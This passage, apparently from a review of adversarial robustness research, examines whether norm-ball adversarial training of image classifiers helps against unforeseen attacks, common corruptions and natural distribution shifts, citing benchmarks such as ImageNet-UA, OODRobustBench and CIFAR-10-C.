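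To estimate human performance, the team took the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three team members and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions and rated their confidence. The three people then labelled the originals, and their average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions. Assuming people would label the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau.

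The team counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did with high confidence. That left 727 invalid images. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, such as seeing a horse as a dog. In the others, they couldn't make out a clear object. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%.

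The match between human accuracy and the plateau may be partly a coincidence. The sample was small, with only three members of the research team, and they also made mistakes on the original images, so the attack didn't cause all of their errors. The images were also designed to fool one network. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work showing that attacks on more robust networks fool people more often, so the share of invalid images may grow as networks become more robust.

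Still, the study allows a rough correction to the necessity argument. Under AutoAttack, this network was wrong on 26.29% of test images. Excluding the invalid ones leaves 19.02% on which the original object was still recognisable. If we accept the team's judgements of validity, an attacker who can make any change in the ball can cause mistakes on at least 19% of images. The true figure could be higher, because AutoAttack searches only for changes in the network's answer and so can't find pictures whose object has changed while the answer has stayed the same.

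Invalid images can also enter training. The team shows an image of a horse that looks like something between a horse and a dog after the ten-step attack used in adversarial training. The network still has to learn to classify it as a horse.

### When classes lie far enough apart

Mangal and colleagues denied that robustness must reduce accuracy, and relied on measurements by Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. The condition is that any two images of different classes lie at least twice the budget apart:

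$$\|x-x'\|\ge 2\varepsilon\quad\text{whenever } c(x)\neq c(x')$$

Suppose images are points on a line, and the data are a cat at 0 and a dog at 1. With a budget of 0.3, an attacker can move the cat anywhere from −0.3 to 0.3 and the dog anywhere from 0.7 to 1.3. A classifier that answers "cat" below 0.5 and "dog" above it is right about both, whatever the attacker does. With a budget of 0.6, the attacker can move either one to 0.5, where any single answer is wrong for one of them. Clean accuracy can still be 100%, but robust accuracy can't exceed 50%.

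Yang and colleagues proved that the condition is enough for any number of classes and dimensions. Their classifier measures the distance from a picture to the nearest possible image of each class and chooses the closest class. They also found that the two closest CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are 0.212 apart in the L-infinity norm, more than three times the required 0.063. Three other image datasets also met the condition at their usual budgets, once the team set aside a few duplicates and very noisy pictures.

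This counters the claim that accuracy and robust accuracy must conflict on these datasets, but it doesn't establish that a perfect score is the right goal. Suppose everything above 0.2 on the line looks like a dog to people, although the data still contain only the cat at 0 and the dog at 1. With a budget of 0.3, the classifier that switches at 0.5 still has perfect clean and robust accuracy. But if an attacker moves the cat to 0.25, people see a dog while the classifier labels it "cat".

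MNIST shows the same gap between distances in the data and the labels people give. Yang and colleagues found that its closest training images from different classes are 0.737 apart, so the condition holds for a budget of 0.3. Yet people gave a different label to 21% of the digits that Tramèr and colleagues had altered by that much. We can infer little about the images in between from the distances between images in a dataset. This is why Mangal and colleagues, in their proof about accuracy under attack, had to assume separately that the true class stays constant within the budget.

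It also qualifies the claim by Bartoldson and colleagues that perfect robustness is impossible. On a separated dataset, a classifier can score 100% by giving even invalid images their original labels. If people judge those images correctly, that classifier is worse than one that scores about 93%, the share left after removing the 727 images.

Even where a perfect classifier would behave correctly, it is hard to find. Building the one in the proof requires knowing every possible image of each class, but a developer has only a sample. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an image in separated data can still lie closer to an image of another class than to any of its own. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) gives a lower bound on the data that robust learning needs in a simple linear setting, even where the data that ordinary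 learning needs doesn't grow with the number of dimensions. In their experiments, Yang and colleagues found that robust networks did much better on training images than on new ones. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, narrowed the gap for two training methods.

### The dimension of a class

Pictures that people would label differently are only some of the images that a network mislabels. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. For an ordinary network, nearly all the "cats" they sampled from this set looked like random noise.

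To collect samples, they started from random noise and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to raise the network's confidence in "cat", stopping once it passed 90%. They then measured in how many directions the samples vary. If λ₁ to λ_D are the variances of the samples along D perpendicular directions, the participation ratio is

$$d=\frac{(\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_D)^2}{\lambda_1^2+\dots+\lambda_D^2}$$

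Three equal variances give a dimension of 3. Variances of 9, 1 and 0 give 100/82, or about 1.2, because 90% of the variance lies in one direction.

The participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and about 10 for real images of one class. A second method, based on each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for real images. The often-quoted contrast between 3,060 and 20 mixes the two measures. On ImageNet, an ordinary network's set had more than 130,000 dimensions out of 150,528.

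Volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks confidently accept exponentially many images that people would reject. They think this explains adversarial examples, because if the "cat" region spreads through nearly all of image space, every picture of a dog lies close to it. In a simplified model where the region is an ellipsoid, the expected squared distance from a random image falls from about 500 to about 50 as the region's dimension rises to its maximum. The trend supports their explanation, but an L-infinity change of 8/255 moves an image a squared distance of at most about 3, so the model doesn't by itself explain why such small attacks succeed.

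They then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks whose robust accuracy ranged from 0% to the low 70s. The more robust networks had lower-dimensional classes, and random images lay further from them. But even the most robust had a participation ratio of about 250. Recognisable animals appeared only in the lowest-dimensional classes of the more robust networks. In one with 71.07% robust accuracy, for example, samples from a class with a participation ratio of 80 looked like deer. So norm-ball training seems to make networks accept less noise, though on MNIST it also made them miss real changes of digit.

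Salvatore and colleagues go further and claim that nobody can solve adversarial examples without reducing the dimension of a network's classes to that of human concepts. The correlation is consistent with this claim but can't establish it. None of the 18 networks was trained specifically to have lower-dimensional classes, so adversarial training may have produced both the robustness and the lower dimension without one causing the other.

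The method of measurement may also account for part of the correlation. Random noise has nearly the maximum dimension. If a network needs only a tiny change to classify noise as a cat, the samples remain almost pure noise, so their dimension stays near the maximum. A high measured dimension and a short distance to the class are then partly the same finding. The 90% threshold may matter too. Robust networks typically have only 60 to 70% confidence in their correct answers, compared with 95% or more for many ordinary networks, so the threshold selects images on which a robust network is unusually confident.

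The human side of the comparison is also uncertain, because nobody measured the dimension of everything people would call a cat. The figures of 10 and 20 describe photographs in a dataset, but people also recognise cats in drawings or behind static. A more direct test of the claim would be to train networks to have lower-dimensional classes, without showing them any attacks, and see whether their robust accuracy rises.

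## Whether robustness to one norm protects against other attacks

Training inside a norm ball can change how a network responds to images well outside it, such as the noise-like "cats" in Salvatore and colleagues' study. Some protection against attacks in other norms follows from geometry, because the balls overlap, but only experiments can show whether training gives protection beyond this overlap.

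### Where the balls overlap

For any list x of d numbers, the two usual norms obey a pair of inequalities, which *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) uses to carry results from one norm to another:

$$\|x\|_\infty \le \|x\|_2 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|x\|_\infty$$

By the left-hand inequality, every change with an L2 norm of at most 8/255 also has an L-infinity norm of at most 8/255. A CIFAR-10 model that withstands all L-infinity changes of up to 8/255 therefore also withstands all L2 changes of up to 8/255, or about 0.03. The guarantee doesn't extend to any larger L2 limit, because an attacker could then put the whole change into one input value and exceed the L-infinity limit. The usual L2 limit of 0.5 is about sixteen times as large as the guaranteed one.

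The right-hand inequality gives the guarantee in the other direction. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a model that withstands all L2 changes of up to 0.5 must also withstand L-infinity changes of up to 0.5/√3072, or about 2.3 brightness levels. That is more than a quarter of the usual L-infinity budget of 8 levels.

These guarantees cover the worst case, and many changes they don't cover still fall inside the other ball. With an L2 budget of 0.5, for example, an attacker can move at most 254 of the 3,072 values by more than 8 levels. L-infinity training could therefore protect against most L2 attacks, unless attackers can succeed by concentrating their changes on a few values.

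*How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) tested this for the L1 norm, which allows even more concentration. The study capped how far an attack could move any single value and looked for the tightest cap that preserved 95% of the attack's successes. Against two standard networks, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the APGD-L1 attack hardly needed concentrated changes. Under the cap, its largest change to any value was typically 16 levels on CIFAR-10 and 4 on ImageNet, compared with 78 and 117 for similar attacks without a cap. Against L-infinity-trained networks, the same attack met the 95% criterion only without a cap. This suggests the training blocked many of the spread-out changes and left the concentrated ones.

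A second attack, SLIDE, still met the criterion on the L-infinity-trained ImageNet network with a cap of 4/255. But SLIDE may have succeeded mainly on images where the network was already vulnerable to perturbations inside the L-infinity ball it was trained on.

### Five kinds of attack at many sizes

The first broad experiment on transfer was *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, by Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019). They trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes, each against one kind of attack at one maximum size, and tested every network against 32 attacks of five kinds: L-infinity, L2, L1, an elastic attack that warps the picture, and a JPEG attack that alters the numbers used to store a compressed picture. Each attack had to make the network predict a randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing just any mistake.

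Training against elastic attacks, which warp the image, transferred poorly to other kinds of attack. Networks trained this way were more robust to warping than to anything else. Training on large warps usually improved accuracy against large warps but reduced accuracy against all four other kinds of attack.

L2 training did better than L-infinity training overall. It gave slightly lower accuracy against L-infinity attacks but higher accuracy against L1, JPEG and elastic attacks. Geometry may explain part of this. These images have 150,528 values, so an L2 limit of 4,800 (on the 0–255 scale) allows every L-infinity change of up to 12.4 levels. That covers most of the L-infinity limit of 16 that Kang and colleagues compared it with. Robustness within that L-infinity limit, however, guarantees L2 robustness only up to 16, a tiny fraction of 4,800.

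Kang and colleagues also showed that the choice of attack sizes can create or hide transfer, because almost any network stays accurate under a very weak attack and almost none does under a very strong one. They therefore chose a range of sizes for each attack. At the smallest size, a network trained on that attack had to be about as accurate as an ordinary network on unaltered images. The largest size had to reduce a trained network's accuracy substantially or confuse people. When they deliberately reported only part of these ranges, the L1 and elastic attacks looked stronger than in the full results. Testing at a single size would also have missed the harm from training on large warps.

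Many of the same researchers followed this with a benchmark called ImageNet-UA, for "unforeseen adversaries". *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), which presented the first version, plotted the accuracy of an L2-trained network under warps of increasing size. The network appeared well protected against small warps, but the protection disappeared as the warps grew.

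That version compared each network with the best result that anyone could expect from training on the attack directly. For an attack A at six sizes ε₁ to ε₆, the score is

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

where Acc is the network's accuracy and ATA is the best accuracy that training on A achieved at that size. A network that scores 100 does as well against A as networks trained on it. The last column of the table averages this score over six attacks: L1, elastic, JPEG, artificial fog, artificial snow and a striped texture called Gabor noise. None of the networks listed had trained on them.

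| Training (limit in brightness levels) | Clean accuracy (%) | Score against L-infinity | Average score, six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| L-infinity, 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L-infinity, 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, 1,200 | 82.3 | 72.9 | 46.8 |
| L2, 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 50.7 |

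Raising the L-infinity limit from 4 to 16 improved the score against L-infinity attacks by 17 points but lowered the unforeseen average by almost 5. Choosing between these networks by L-infinity score alone would therefore have favored the one that did worse on average against unforeseen attacks. Still, every adversarially trained network in the table scored at least twice as high on unforeseen attacks as the ordinary one. L2 training helped substantially against every unforeseen attack except fog. Training on both norms at once took twice as much computation as L2 training and raised the best average only from 50.7 to 50.9.

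### ImageNet-UA with nineteen attacks

In 2023 Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues rewrote *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* around 19 attacks, 18 of them new. Each attack has its own adjustable settings, such as the brightness of every snowflake. The attacker limits these settings with a norm, much as Mohapatra and colleagues limited the angle of a rotation, and uses PGD to search for the most damaging ones. In one test, accuracy averaged 74.1% when the attacker tried 1,000 random settings per image, but 7.2% when it used a gradient-based search instead.

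The main score is the average accuracy under eight of the attacks at medium strength. Four are versions of the elastic, JPEG, snow and Gabor attacks. The others overlay rings like wood grain or coloured polygons ("kaleidoscope"), make parts of the picture blocky, or shift the colours within horizontal bars ("glitch"). People labelled 91.2% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 95.4% of the originals, so most attacked images kept their class. Their accuracy fell most under glitch, to 80.2%.

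The table gives results on ImageNet in per cent. The L-infinity attack is a PGD attack at 4/255.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under L-infinity attack | Average accuracy, eight unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| ResNet-50, L-infinity 8/255 | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 |
| ResNet-50, L2 5 | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 |
| ConvNeXt-base, L-infinity 4/255 | 76.1 | 58.0 | 22.3 |
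| Vision transformer, L-infinity 4/255 | 76.8 | 57.1 | 25.8 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 |
| DINOv2, ordinary | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 |

L-infinity training raised the ResNet-50's average accuracy from 1.6% to 10.0%, but the gains were uneven. Accuracy rose from 6.3% to 23.9% under the wood-grain attack and from 0.1% to 15.6% under snow, but barely changed under kaleidoscope (0.0% to 0.7%) or Gabor noise (0.9% to 1.2%). ConvNeXt-base, a newer design, gained more, averaging 9.7% with ordinary training and 22.3% with L-infinity training.

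Some networks did well without any adversarial training. ConvNeXt-V2-large averaged 19.2%, nearly twice the average of the L-infinity-trained ResNet-50, even though small pixel changes fooled it every time. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that norm robustness isn't necessary for robustness to unforeseen attacks. The necessity argument concerns only attackers who can make any change in the norm ball, so this conclusion doesn't refute it. Despite its higher average, ConvNeXt-V2-large scored 0.0% under the JPEG attack, so an attacker who could choose among the eight attacks would always beat it.

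DINOv2, a large model trained on unlabelled images, has the highest average in the table at 27.7%, but testing with PGD may overstate its robustness. When Kaufmann and colleagues switched to two stronger attacks from AutoAttack, its L-infinity accuracy fell from 15.3% to 0.0%, while that of the L-infinity-trained ResNet-50 fell only from 38.9% to 33.8%. The eight unforeseen attacks also rely on PGD, so a better search for adversarial examples might lower DINOv2's average too.

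Several methods improved on plain norm training. On a CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, L-infinity training at 4/255 averaged 37.3%. Combining it with PixMix, which alters training images without attacking the network, raised this to 45.1%, though PixMix alone reached only 15.0%. The Meta Noise Generator, which trains on several norms, averaged 51.1%. Kaufmann and colleagues present this as a large gain over a network trained only on L2, which scored 21.4%, but another L2-trained network in the same paper scored 45.8%. Ordinary L-infinity training reached about the same score as the Meta Noise Generator, 51.5%, when it used a thousand times as many images, all synthetic. On 100 ImageNet classes, perceptual training scored 26.2%, or 29.5% with the penalty on feature variation, compared with 25.0% for the best norm-trained network.

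### Correlations across hundreds of models

Finding out whether progress on the norm-ball benchmark usually brings progress elsewhere requires comparing many networks. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared 706 models, most of them trained against a single norm. It tested CIFAR-10 models trained at 8/255 in the L-infinity norm on six unforeseen attacks: a larger L-infinity attack of 12/255, an L2 attack of 0.5, a warping attack, a recolouring attack and two attacks limited by perceptual distance.

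The study measured this relation with R², the share of the variation in models' scores on one attack that a straight line can predict from their scores on another. R² was above 0.7 between attacks in different norms, and between attacks in the same norm at different budgets. L-infinity scores also predicted resistance to recolouring well. But R² was close to zero for the warping attack and the stronger perceptual attack, so L-infinity scores on CIFAR-10 were almost no help in predicting a model's resistance to them.

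One of their baseline networks shows the same division. Its robust accuracy was 49.4% on the attack it was trained to resist and averaged 45.5% on the two norm-bounded unforeseen attacks, but only 19.1% on the other four. Two networks built to handle blur and similar corruptions, without adversarial training, scored 0.0% on both groups.

Across all the models, average accuracy on the six unforeseen attacks was lower than accuracy on the training attack by 18 points for CIFAR-10 L-infinity models, 42 for CIFAR-10 L2 models and 22 for ImageNet L-infinity models. The size of these gaps depends on how strong the chosen attacks are. For instance, the L2 models faced an L-infinity attack of 8/255, although robustness to L2 perturbations of up to 0.5 guarantees robustness only to L-infinity perturbations of up to 2.3/255.

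The gap also widens as models improve. The CIFAR-10 model most robust to L-infinity attacks scored 70.7% on them and 35.8% on unforeseen attacks, while a much weaker model scored 43.3% and 24.8%. The stronger model's lead was 27 points on L-infinity attacks but only 11 on unforeseen ones. Li and colleagues extrapolated their fitted lines to a hypothetical model with perfect robust accuracy in its own norm. They predicted that on CIFAR-10 it would average 52% on unforeseen attacks if trained in L-infinity and 35% if trained in L2, and that on ImageNet it would average 52% if trained in L-infinity.

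These ceilings assume that future methods follow the same trend, and a few existing ones don't. A network trained with hypersphere embedding, which rescales features to a fixed length, ranked only 70th by L-infinity robustness, at 53.8%, but still averaged 46.2% on unforeseen attacks. Larger networks deviated from the trend in the opposite direction, gaining much more on their own benchmark than on the other attacks.

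*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) is more encouraging about transfer between norms. It fine-tuned 40 pretrained networks on six small datasets, including aircraft, flowers and satellite images, using only L-infinity changes of 4/255. It then tested them on 23 kinds of perturbation, made up of four AutoAttack methods in each of three norms and 11 corruptions such as noise and blur. The L2 budget was 2.0, about 127 times what the L-infinity training could guarantee, yet on two of the datasets the best networks kept more than 80% accuracy in every category of test. An L2 change of 2.0 spread evenly over an image of this size moves each value by only 1.3 levels, compared with up to 4 in training, so many such changes are well within the training limit.

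For each pair of test categories, the study also ranked the networks and measured how closely the two rankings agreed. The average correlation was 0.795, where 1 would mean the rankings always matched. It was 0.850 among large networks and 0.611 among small ones. The average calls for some caution because it uses absolute values, so a strong negative correlation would count as much as a positive one. It also includes accuracy on unaltered images, and some networks had learned their task badly and did poorly on everything. The networks' total accuracy across six datasets and five categories ranged from 2.74 to 19.79 out of a possible 30. None of the tests involved adversarial warping or recolouring, where Li and colleagues found the sharpest contrasts.

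Robustness still transfers only partly between norms for models on RobustBench, the main leaderboard. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten of these models in several norms. Their average accuracy over the norms was 12.3 points below their L-infinity score, and their worst result was 23.5 points below it. The L-infinity-trained models were consistently weakest against L1 attacks.

Results are far worse when the attacker can choose from many attacks. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai et al., 2023) tested 16 defended models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. Average robustness had improved over time, but every model did worse than random guessing against the worst of the 180 attacks.

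### How much the transfer is worth

Norm-trained networks usually do better than undefended ones on attacks they weren't trained against. This is evidence that norm-ball training teaches a network something useful outside the ball. The training fails completely against some attacks, as in the MNIST test where changes to the background reduced accuracy to 0%, but it often gives some protection against other norms and recolouring.

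The same networks do much worse on unforeseen attacks than on their own benchmarks. The L-infinity-trained ResNet-50 was about a quarter as accurate on ImageNet-UA as it was against L-infinity attacks, and the leading CIFAR-10 model in *OODRobustBench* kept about half of its accuracy. If the trend that Li and colleagues found continues, about half of the unforeseen attacks would still succeed against a model with a perfect score inside the norm ball. The evidence therefore supports the claim that norm training often helps somewhat against other attacks, but not the claim that solving norm-bounded perturbations would come close to solving the wider problem.

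One can judge whether modest transfer justifies the loss of clean accuracy by using the ImageNet-UA results in place of robust accuracy in Goodfellow's break-even formula. L-infinity training lowered the ResNet-50's clean accuracy by 21.6 points. If all attackers made L-infinity changes of 4/255, the L-infinity-trained network would be more accurate overall than the normally trained one if more than 36% of inputs were attacked. If attackers instead used the eight unforeseen attacks equally often, L-infinity training would raise accuracy on attacked images by only 8.4 points, and the break-even share would rise to 72%. For ConvNeXt-base, which lost less clean accuracy and gained more robustness, the break-even share under the unforeseen attacks is 38%.

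## Whether norm-ball training helps with natural changes in images

Goodfellow's break-even formula applies a robust model's lower clean accuracy to all unattacked inputs. But unattacked images are often noisy, blurred, foggy or unlike anything in the training data. If norm-ball training helped with those images, it could be worth using even where attackers are rare.

The norm ball covers very few natural changes in images. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) measures how far standard artificial corruptions move a CIFAR-10 image. Mild Gaussian noise moves it by about 2.2 in the L2 norm and the thickest fog by about 10.2, while the usual L2 ball has a radius of 0.5. Any benefit must therefore come from how the training changes the network's behavior on images outside the ball.

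### Random noise and the nearest mistake

One theoretical reason to expect such a benefit comes from *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), which argued that adversarial examples and mistakes on images with random noise are two signs of the same weakness.

Their argument starts with a classifier whose boundary between right and wrong answers is flat. Suppose someone adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every value in an image, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can cause a mistake. That part is a single random number, also with a standard deviation of 0.1, and it exceeds 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time. The boundary must therefore be about 0.23 away. In general, for noise of standard deviation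 σ and an error rate μ, the distance is

$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

The noise's total length is much greater than 0.23 because it also has a part in every other direction. Its typical L2 length is σ√n for an image with n values, which is 5.5 on CIFAR-10 and about 39 on an ImageNet input with 150,528 values. An attacker who moves straight toward the boundary can succeed with a change 24 times smaller than the noise on CIFAR-10 and nearly 170 times smaller on ImageNet. A classifier can therefore be right 99% of the time in heavy noise and still have adversarial examples that nobody would notice.

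Neural networks have curved boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked how well the formula fits them. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate, then used PGD to search for the nearest mistake. Most distances were close to the prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated the most, and its mistakes were further away than predicted.

By the formula, a classifier would have to cut its error rate in the same noise from 1% to about one in 3.5 million to move a flat boundary out to the usual budget of 0.5.

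A classifier's error rate in Gaussian noise limits how robust it can be around noisy images. If the error rate on noisy copies of an image is μ, and μ is below one half, then at least half of those copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of a misclassified point, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This theorem holds for any classifier, so no classifier can be robust around noisy images without being accurate on them. Benchmarks, however, measure robustness around clean images, which does not guarantee accuracy in noise. The MNIST network that Madry and colleagues trained resisted small perturbations much better than an ordinary network but did no better in noise.

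Ford and colleagues also tested several published defences that other researchers had already broken, and found that none had improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. Testing in noise takes little effort and could have revealed early on that these defences were weak.

### Why fog and contrast get worse

Noise is only one kind of natural change. CIFAR-10-C, a standard benchmark, applies 15 artificial corruptions to the test images at five levels of severity. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) uses it to compare an ordinary network with one trained adversarially and one trained with AutoAugment, a mixture of image transformations that its designers had tuned for accuracy on clean images. The paper removes AutoAugment's brightness and contrast changes because the benchmark contains them. The table gives accuracy in per cent for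 some of the corruptions.

| Images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96 | 87 | 97 |
| Shot noise | 68 | 83 | 78 |
| Glass blur | 57 | 80 | 76 |
| JPEG compression | 80 | 85 | 81 |
| Brightness | 95 | 87 | 96 |
| Contrast | 82 | 77 | 95 |
| Fog | 90 | 73 | 95 |
| Average, all 15 corruptions | 77 | 81 | 86 |

Whether adversarial training helped overall depends on how one averages the results. It raised mean accuracy by about four points. But Yin and colleagues also used a common score that divides a network's error on each corruption by the ordinary network's error and averages the ratios. Adversarial training made that score 8% worse, because it nearly tripled the errors on fog and brightness, where the ordinary network had made few.

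Yin and colleagues explained the pattern in terms of frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, in which slow waves (low frequencies) carry gradual changes across the picture and fast waves (high frequencies) carry fine detail. Noise adds a lot of fine detail and blur removes it, while fog and changes in contrast mostly alter the slow waves. Yin and colleagues proposed that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore fine detail and rely on the slow waves, so its accuracy drops more when those change.

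One experiment compared an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one by adding noise of a fixed L2 size to images, one frequency at a time. The ordinary network was robust only at the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network was much more robust at high frequencies but slightly less robust at the lowest. With larger noise confined to the very lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one.

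The frequency account doesn't predict every result. Training on noise with the same frequencies as fog cut accuracy in the thickest fog from 74% to 46%, when it should have helped if low-frequency weakness were the whole problem. Yin and colleagues suspect that natural images hold so much of their content in low frequencies that a network can't learn to ignore those frequencies as it can ignore fine detail.

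### Smaller budgets for corruptions

Kireev and colleagues thought earlier studies had undersold adversarial training by testing models built for the usual attack budgets. They trained ResNet-18 networks at many budgets and measured accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. Ordinary training gave about 74.6%. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 gave 73.8%, slightly worse than no defence, but a budget of 1/255 gave 82.7%. The best L2 budget, 0.1, gave 83.4% and cost only 1.5 points of clean accuracy. (Ford and colleagues did find a gain with a network trained at 8/255. Kireev and colleagues attribute the different numbers to their smaller network and other settings.)

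The networks trained at small budgets were also better calibrated, meaning their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. On corrupted images, L-infinity training reduced the average gap between the two from 16.6 points to 10.8. Results on fog and contrast still got worse.

These results show that norm-ball training can help against corruptions, but they are evidence against the idea that progress on the norm-ball benchmark also improves robustness to corruptions. The best training budget for corruptions was an eighth of the benchmark's budget, and raising it further made the network more robust to attacks but less accurate on corrupted images.

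The gains also shrank on larger images. On 100 ImageNet classes, ordinary training scored 47.5% on corrupted images, L-infinity training 47.7% and L2 training 48.4%. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of ordinary image edits without adversarial perturbations, scored 52.3% on the same test and 86.6% on CIFAR-10-C. A version of AugMix that also penalises inconsistent answers reached 59.3% and 88.6%. Adding Kireev and colleagues' adversarial training method, which perturbs the signals inside the network as well as the pixels, raised that version's scores to 61.1% and 89.6%.

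### New photographs

Artificial fog is a substitute for the changes in images that a deployed classifier has to handle. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions, including several sets of unedited photographs. One of these sets, ImageNetV2, is a newer test set collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. People classify the old and new photographs about equally well, but every ordinary model does worse on the new ones.

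Models with higher clean accuracy also do better on new photographs, so a plain comparison can mistake general accuracy for robustness. Taori and colleagues fitted a curve β that predicts a model's accuracy on the new photographs from its clean accuracy, using 78 models trained without any robustness method. They then defined two measures:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)\big),\qquad \tau(f')=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}(f')-\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}(f)$$

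Effective robustness, ρ, is how far a model's accuracy on the new photographs exceeds what its clean accuracy predicts. Relative robustness, τ, is the change in accuracy on the new photographs when a method turns model f into f′. Suppose a network scores 70% on clean images and 58% on new ones, exactly as predicted, and a defence lowers these scores to 60% and 50%. The curve predicts 47% for a model with 60% clean accuracy, so the defended model has an effective robustness of +3 points. But the defence has a relative robustness of −8 points, because accuracy on the new images fell from 58% to 50%.

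On ImageNetV2, most robustness methods added little or nothing by either measure. Effective robustness to norm-bounded attacks had a correlation of −0.05 with effective robustness on the new photographs, so one did not predict the other. For artificial corruptions, the correlation was 0.24. According to *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, later work found a closer link between robustness to artificial changes and robustness to natural ones when researchers tested a broad range of artificial changes, but a single norm ball covers only a narrow range.

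Norm-trained models did show effective robustness on video, where a model is scored on the frame it classifies worst among near-identical neighbours. The differences between these frames are the natural change most like a small perturbation. The norm-trained models beat the predicted accuracy by an average of 6.7 points on one video dataset and 4.9 on the other. But their accuracy was so much lower to begin with that the norm-trained ResNet-50s still did worse than ordinary ones, by 8.5 points on the first dataset and 0.7 on the second.

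The clearest success was on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. One adversarially trained model beat the prediction by 22.7 points and its normally trained counterpart by 5.7 points. This would fit the frequency account, since a painting usually keeps an object's coarse shape but changes its fine texture.

Taori and colleagues found that only training on larger and more varied data helped with several natural shifts, though unevenly. The best such model dropped 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the expected 8.6. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) reached a similar conclusion from 55 models. Within a given architecture, increasing robustness to attacks reduced robustness to natural changes, while pre-training on more data, or without labels, improved it.

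Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They tested the models on corruptions, renditions, coloured geometric masks and other visible changes, and measured how often a change made a correct answer wrong. This rate fell by 3.2 percentage points with each tenfold increase in data, so their fitted line drops only from about 36% to 23% over the whole range. The rate fell by 13.4 points with each tenfold increase in model size, but larger models also tended to have more training data, so the two figures partly measure the same thing. The largest DINOv2 model had the lowest rate, 10.3%, and models trained on about 155 times as much data did no better.

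Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50s on the masks, though they did not test norm-ball training. The networks learned to handle new mask shapes but not new colours. Training on a visible change, like training on a norm ball, therefore had trouble generalising beyond its training examples.

Norm-trained networks may still be a useful starting point for handling natural shifts. *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) averaged the weights of networks trained against different norms, and could find mixtures that did well on a natural shift using only a few examples of it. However, those examples must be available before a mixture can be chosen.

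### New tasks and readable gradients

Defenders of norm-ball training also point to by-products: features that suit new tasks, gradients that people can interpret, and closer agreement with the brain. These are distinct from broader robustness, which is a trained classifier's ability to keep its accuracy when its inputs change. But they matter to Mangal and colleagues' argument that a network fooled by small perturbations must be relying on the wrong features. If that is right, norm-ball training should give a network better features.

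The best evidence comes from *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020), which trained ImageNet networks with and without L2 attacks and adapted them to 12 other datasets. The simpler method froze each network and trained only a new final layer on its features. With this method, the robust networks did at least as well as the standard ones on all 12 datasets, even though they were less accurate on ImageNet. The average gain was about 5 points, but more than half of the total gain came from CIFAR-10 (81.3% to 95.5%) and CIFAR-100 (60.1% to 81.2%). Retraining the whole network instead reduced the average gain to under 1 point.

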